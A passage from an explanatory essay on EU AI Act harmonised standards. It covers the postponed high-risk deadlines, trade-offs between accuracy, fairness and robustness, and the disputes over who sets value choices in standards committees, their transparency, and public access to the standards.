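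The presumption makes the decision rule more important. If a cited standard required a lower bound of at least 90% on the detection rate, the tuberculosis classifier with 368 detections out of 400 would not comply, and its provider could not claim the presumption. If the standard required only "a detection rate of 90%", the provider could claim the presumption based on the measured 92%, and an authority would then need evidence that the classifier falls short.

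EN 18286, the first standard in the series, is a process standard. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as translating legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July 2026. The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, took effect on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

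Europe needed a new standard because, in the Commission's view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Every cited standard will have an annex that maps its clauses to the Act and shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but this does not establish that its CV tool is unbiased or robust.

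The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the quality management standard, all the others were still in preparation. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment only in October.

These delays helped to change the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, citing the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the new dates are:

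| Date | High-risk systems affected |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The CV tool falls under the first date. DIN opened its robustness project only 16 months before that date, so the tool's provider may have to comply before there is a cited standard on robustness. The provider would then have to show by other means that the tool is robust enough.

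For machinery, such as the linen cart, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also makes some bias tests easier to do. The permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now extends to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, still only where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards. The hospital could therefore have a legal basis for checking its own shortlists for ethnic bias, although the new provision does not require it to.

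### When a result expires

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. NIST considers evaluation results time-bound in general, and especially so for AI, because the environment changes and some systems keep learning. The tuberculosis classifier might lose accuracy when the hospital buys new X-ray machines, even if its software doesn't change.

A requirement should therefore state when a result stops being valid. A fixed period, such as one year, is simple but can be too long for a chatbot whose provider updates it every month. Retesting after every change is safer, but 1,000 confirmed cases of tuberculosis are expensive to collect. A compromise is to run a short test after each update and repeat the full test if the result changes by more than a stated amount. Testing the old and new versions on the same X-rays takes fewer cases than two separate tests. But a provider that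 reuses those X-rays for many updates may end up fitting the classifier to them, so the laboratory has to replace some of them.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For a language model, it is hard to tell in advance which changes are substantial, because a small adjustment to its training can alter its answers to unrelated questions.

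The 2026 amendment adds an incentive to leave old systems unchanged, even when they are biased. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A provider that redesigns an old CV tool to remove a bias would have to comply with all the new rules, while a competitor that leaves the bias in place would not.

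Some changes become visible only when a system is in use. In a report for NIST, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to measure systems after deployment, including to confirm that they work reliably in real conditions and to track unforeseen outputs and drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance). They say best practices and validated methods for this are still at an early stage. A standard can already require a provider to monitor its system, but specifying how large a change should cancel a certificate will be harder.

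### When the four properties conflict

A system usually has to meet several requirements at once, and improving one property can make another worse. Suppose the tuberculosis classifier must detect 90% of cases on ordinary X-rays and 87% on images from portable machines, with a gap of at most 4 percentage points between men and women. The provider has three versions:

| Version | Ordinary X-rays | Portable X-rays | Gap between men and women |
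|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 2 points |
| B | 92% | 90% | 6 points |
| C | 91% | 88% | 3 points |

If we ignore sampling error, only version C passes, although it detects the fewest cases on ordinary X-rays. A provider that advertised A's 95%, B's 90% and A's gap of 2 points would be combining results that no single version achieves. All the figures should therefore come from the same version with the same settings.

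Researchers have measured several such conflicts. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested randomised smoothing on image classifiers with different amounts of added noise. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified about 67% of the images correctly but could not certify any image for a change of size 1. With noise of 1, it could certify about a third of the images for such a change, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

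Safety measures can increase bias. Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. A chatbot provider that used such a classifier to block more hate speech could silence some of the people it meant to protect, and an overall count of blocked messages would show the benefit but not this harm.

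Interpretability can conflict with safety when people rely too much on what they see, as in Goldstein and colleagues' apartment-price experiments. But interpretability does not have to reduce accuracy, although that is the trade-off engineers most often assume. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a readable model predicted deaths from pneumonia about as accurately as the best opaque ones. A provider that claims it had to give up one property for another should therefore have to report the alternatives it tried and their results.

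Each added requirement also makes it harder for a good system to pass. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all. A committee can require larger samples so that good systems fail less often by chance. Lowering the thresholds would also let more systems pass, including some worse ones.

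## Who makes the value choices inside a definition

A committee that lowers the passing threshold so that more tuberculosis classifiers pass accepts that doctors will miss a few more sick patients. Measurement can estimate how many, but it cannot settle whether that number is tolerable, which groups an auditor should compare, which errors are worse, or whose understanding makes a system interpretable. A hospital can count how many nurses with foreign qualifications its CV-screening tool rejects, but the count doesn't show whether the hospital ought to protect them as a group.

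People often make such choices without noticing, because a number hides them. Suppose the classifier gives each patient a probability of having tuberculosis, and the hospital orders a laboratory test for everyone above a cut-off. To keep total harm as low as possible, it should test a patient whenever

probability × harm of a missed case > (1 − probability) × harm of an unnecessary test

At the cut-off, c, the two sides are equal, which gives

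harm of a missed case / harm of an unnecessary test = (1 − c) / c

A cut-off of 10% therefore treats a missed case as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a cut-off of 2% treats it as 49 times as bad. An engineer who picks 10% because it is a round number has also chosen that 9-to-1 weighting. Doctors can estimate how many people an untreated patient will infect, but someone still has to weigh those infections against the trouble unnecessary tests cause healthy people.

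### Committees, legislators or providers

Experts on standards committees could make the choice, or legislators and courts, or the providers of AI systems. The CV tool in the shoe example is a good test of each option because it has equal true-positive rates but a selection-rate ratio of only 0.53.

Since 1985, the EU has limited product laws to essential requirements and left the details to standards committees. The European Commission defends this arrangement for AI, describing standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. It says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that fulfils the law. On this view, CEN and CENELEC could make equal true-positive rates compulsory. The CV tool would pass, and buyers could compare it with its rivals. But choosing a fairness metric is a value judgement, unlike setting the thickness of a cable's insulation.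 Candidates who think equal selection rates matter more would have been overruled by committee members they cannot vote out.

Critics of this arrangement want elected institutions to make the political decisions. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that the EU's system was supposed to keep political decisions within EU institutions and leave only "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. It concludes that the AI Act effectively delegates political decisions too.

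Legislators can choose a metric, as New York City did for hiring tools, but a law as broad as the AI Act could hardly name one for every use. Courts have not settled on one either. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that European judges decide discrimination cases largely by context, without a consistent measure of how large a disparity must be. Courts also can't rule until someone brings a case. Napolitano gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company whose practices reached the EU's Court of Justice only because someone refused credit challenged the decision.

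In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue instead that standards should prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with a legitimate say in each setting can decide what fairness requires. They think standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions, and would probably avoid them by writing down whatever consensus already exists, which would leave the decision to providers. For the CV tool, the provider would publish all four metrics, and the hospital and its staff could discuss whether a ratio of 0.53 is acceptable.

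The draft European standard on bias adopts only part of this idea. Providers justify their metrics in bias profiles, but the public cannot see them. Napolitano objects that applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or which biases it found. Most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance, so an outsider may never check the justification.

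The draft might also have trouble with the Commission's review. The Commission says its checklist for harmonised standards includes whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A well-justified choice isn't arbitrary, but the draft lets two providers of similar tools justify opposite choices.

Disclosure works best where the reader has some power to act on it. The hospital can decide not to buy the tool, but a nurse who needs a job has little choice about applying. For recruitment, it would therefore make sense for a standard to specify how to calculate all four metrics and require providers to publish them, and for a legislator or an accountable regulator to decide which metrics must reach a minimum.

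### Who sits on the European committee

The case for leaving value choices to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 depends partly on who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, put academia at 16% of the committee and civil society at 9% in questions that the European Commission (2025) answered in January. A year later, the Commission had no official statistics but cited the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

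Both descriptions could be accurate, because they use different categories. "Independent", for instance, might include a self-employed consultant whose clients are AI companies. Also, only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded to the survey in spring 2025, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents (74 of 146) came from outside industry, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the other 49 did.

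Membership figures are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

The EU helps pay for this participation through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these cover standardisation in every field. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with long procedures, high costs and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works.

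The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good argument for having engineers write test methods, but a weaker one for letting industry decide which errors are worse, because a biased system usually harms people other than the companies that use a bias standard.

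### A faster procedure

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. During the enquiry, national standards bodies vote and interested parties can comment through them. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

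This procedure favours organisations that could already afford to be active, and it reduces the other experts' part in writing the text. Postponing comments is a more serious problem. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that the bias standard doesn't require tests of real-world outcomes. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, the standard will be published without that requirement, and providers can rely on it until the next edition.

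CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small companies and the environment, and that the enquiry is still open to everyone. The first enquiry shows that national bodies can still stop a draft. In January 2026 the quality management standard failed to win enough support, counted either by country or by population. The committee received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed responses to them.

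The measures did not produce the standards on time. The bias draft reached its enquiry only in October 2026. Delay also gave the committees influence over when the law would apply. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support. The amendment that became law in July 2026 set fixed dates instead.

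### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

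The complaint relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in a dispute over stone used under a Dublin building. The Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission monitors how standards bodies write them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the Commission must also make sure the process is open and accountable.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited.

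The Commission offered less on transparency. It said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. It attached an answer from CEN and CENELEC, which said their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, including with a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

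The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to JTC 21 would exclude companies that sell AI systems. But none of the four specific requests would exclude anyone, so an engineer from an AI company could keep her seat and state who employs her. The Commission also argued that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That objection applies more to disclosing minutes and drafts than to disclosing a list of employers.

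The two sides also disagreed about the law. The Commission said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes do not qualify. It also said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

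Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

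The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so affiliations and minutes may well stay confidential. This matters little for a test method, because other laboratories can try it and see whether it works. They cannot check a value choice this way, so if a committee decides that precision matters more than selection rates, a reader has reason to ask who argued for that decision and who paid them.

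### Paying to read the law

National standards bodies sell European standards and use copyright to protect their sales. This is awkward once a standard has legal effects. A rejected nurse can read the AI Act online for free, but she might have to buy the document that explains how a provider can show that it has complied.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this practice after the Commission refused to give them four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards with this status. The quality management standard EN 18286 gained that status when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026. The draft on bias does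 not have it yet, so the judgment does not give people access to the draft while they can still influence it.

Free access creates a problem for ISO and IEC because Europe often adopts their documents, and customers elsewhere have less reason to buy one that Europeans can read for free. According to *Common Specifications*, a 2025 brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), nobody had submitted a harmonised standard based on an ISO/IEC document for citation since March 2024, and the two organisations were in litigation with the Commission. The dispute could affect AI directly, since ETUC reported in February 2026 that JTC 21 expected an ISO/IEC standard on logging to support the Act's record-keeping rules.

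If standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These would be official acts rather than a private body's copyright, and a public institution, though not a legislature, would answer for the choices in them. Kommerskollegium worries that, under proposals for other product laws, common specifications could replace standards instead of remaining a last resort, without similar consultation safeguards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them for AI, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

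On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. It would create repositories where anyone could read, for free, standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Standards bodies would have to do more to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would have new transparency duties. The Commission expects its proposals to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, and someone will have to replace any income the standards bodies lose.

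### Rights, ethics and trust

Some human-rights groups think standards bodies avoid value choices by using vague words. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors, took part in the Seoul summit where ISO, IEC and ITU promised to pay more attention to human rights. *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) argues that standards often cover only a few rights or replace them with words such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust".

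The change of wording affects what a rejected nurse can argue. A right belongs to a person, and someone has a duty to respect it, so if a standard refers to a right not to suffer discrimination, she can ask whether the hospital violated it. Trust is an attitude, which the provider of the CV tool could increase just by sending friendlier rejection letters, so a standard that refers only to trustworthy recruitment gives her much less to argue with.

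The Global Network Initiative also criticises AI standards that refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human-rights norms. Where the law does not prohibit discrimination against disabled people, a hospital could satisfy such a clause without checking how the CV tool treats them.

The usual answer is that an international standard has to work under many legal systems. Some ISO members come from countries that criminalise homosexuality, for example, and would probably oppose a standard that required employers to test for bias against gay applicants. A reference to local law lets countries share test methods while disagreeing about whom to protect. The Global Network Initiative accepts that this makes standards usable across jurisdictions, but objects that people then get unequal protection.

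This answer justifies leaving the legal consequences to each country, but not leaving rights out of the standard. An international standard could require results for a minimum list of groups and let national law determine which gaps are unlawful. The draft European standard already starts from the list in the EU Charter. Outside Europe, a committee could start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have ratified. Its list names race, sex, religion and national origin, but includes age and disability only as "other status", so the committee would have to decide whether to add them. The committee would still have to choose a metric, since a right to equal treatment could mean equal selection rates or equal chances for qualified candidates.
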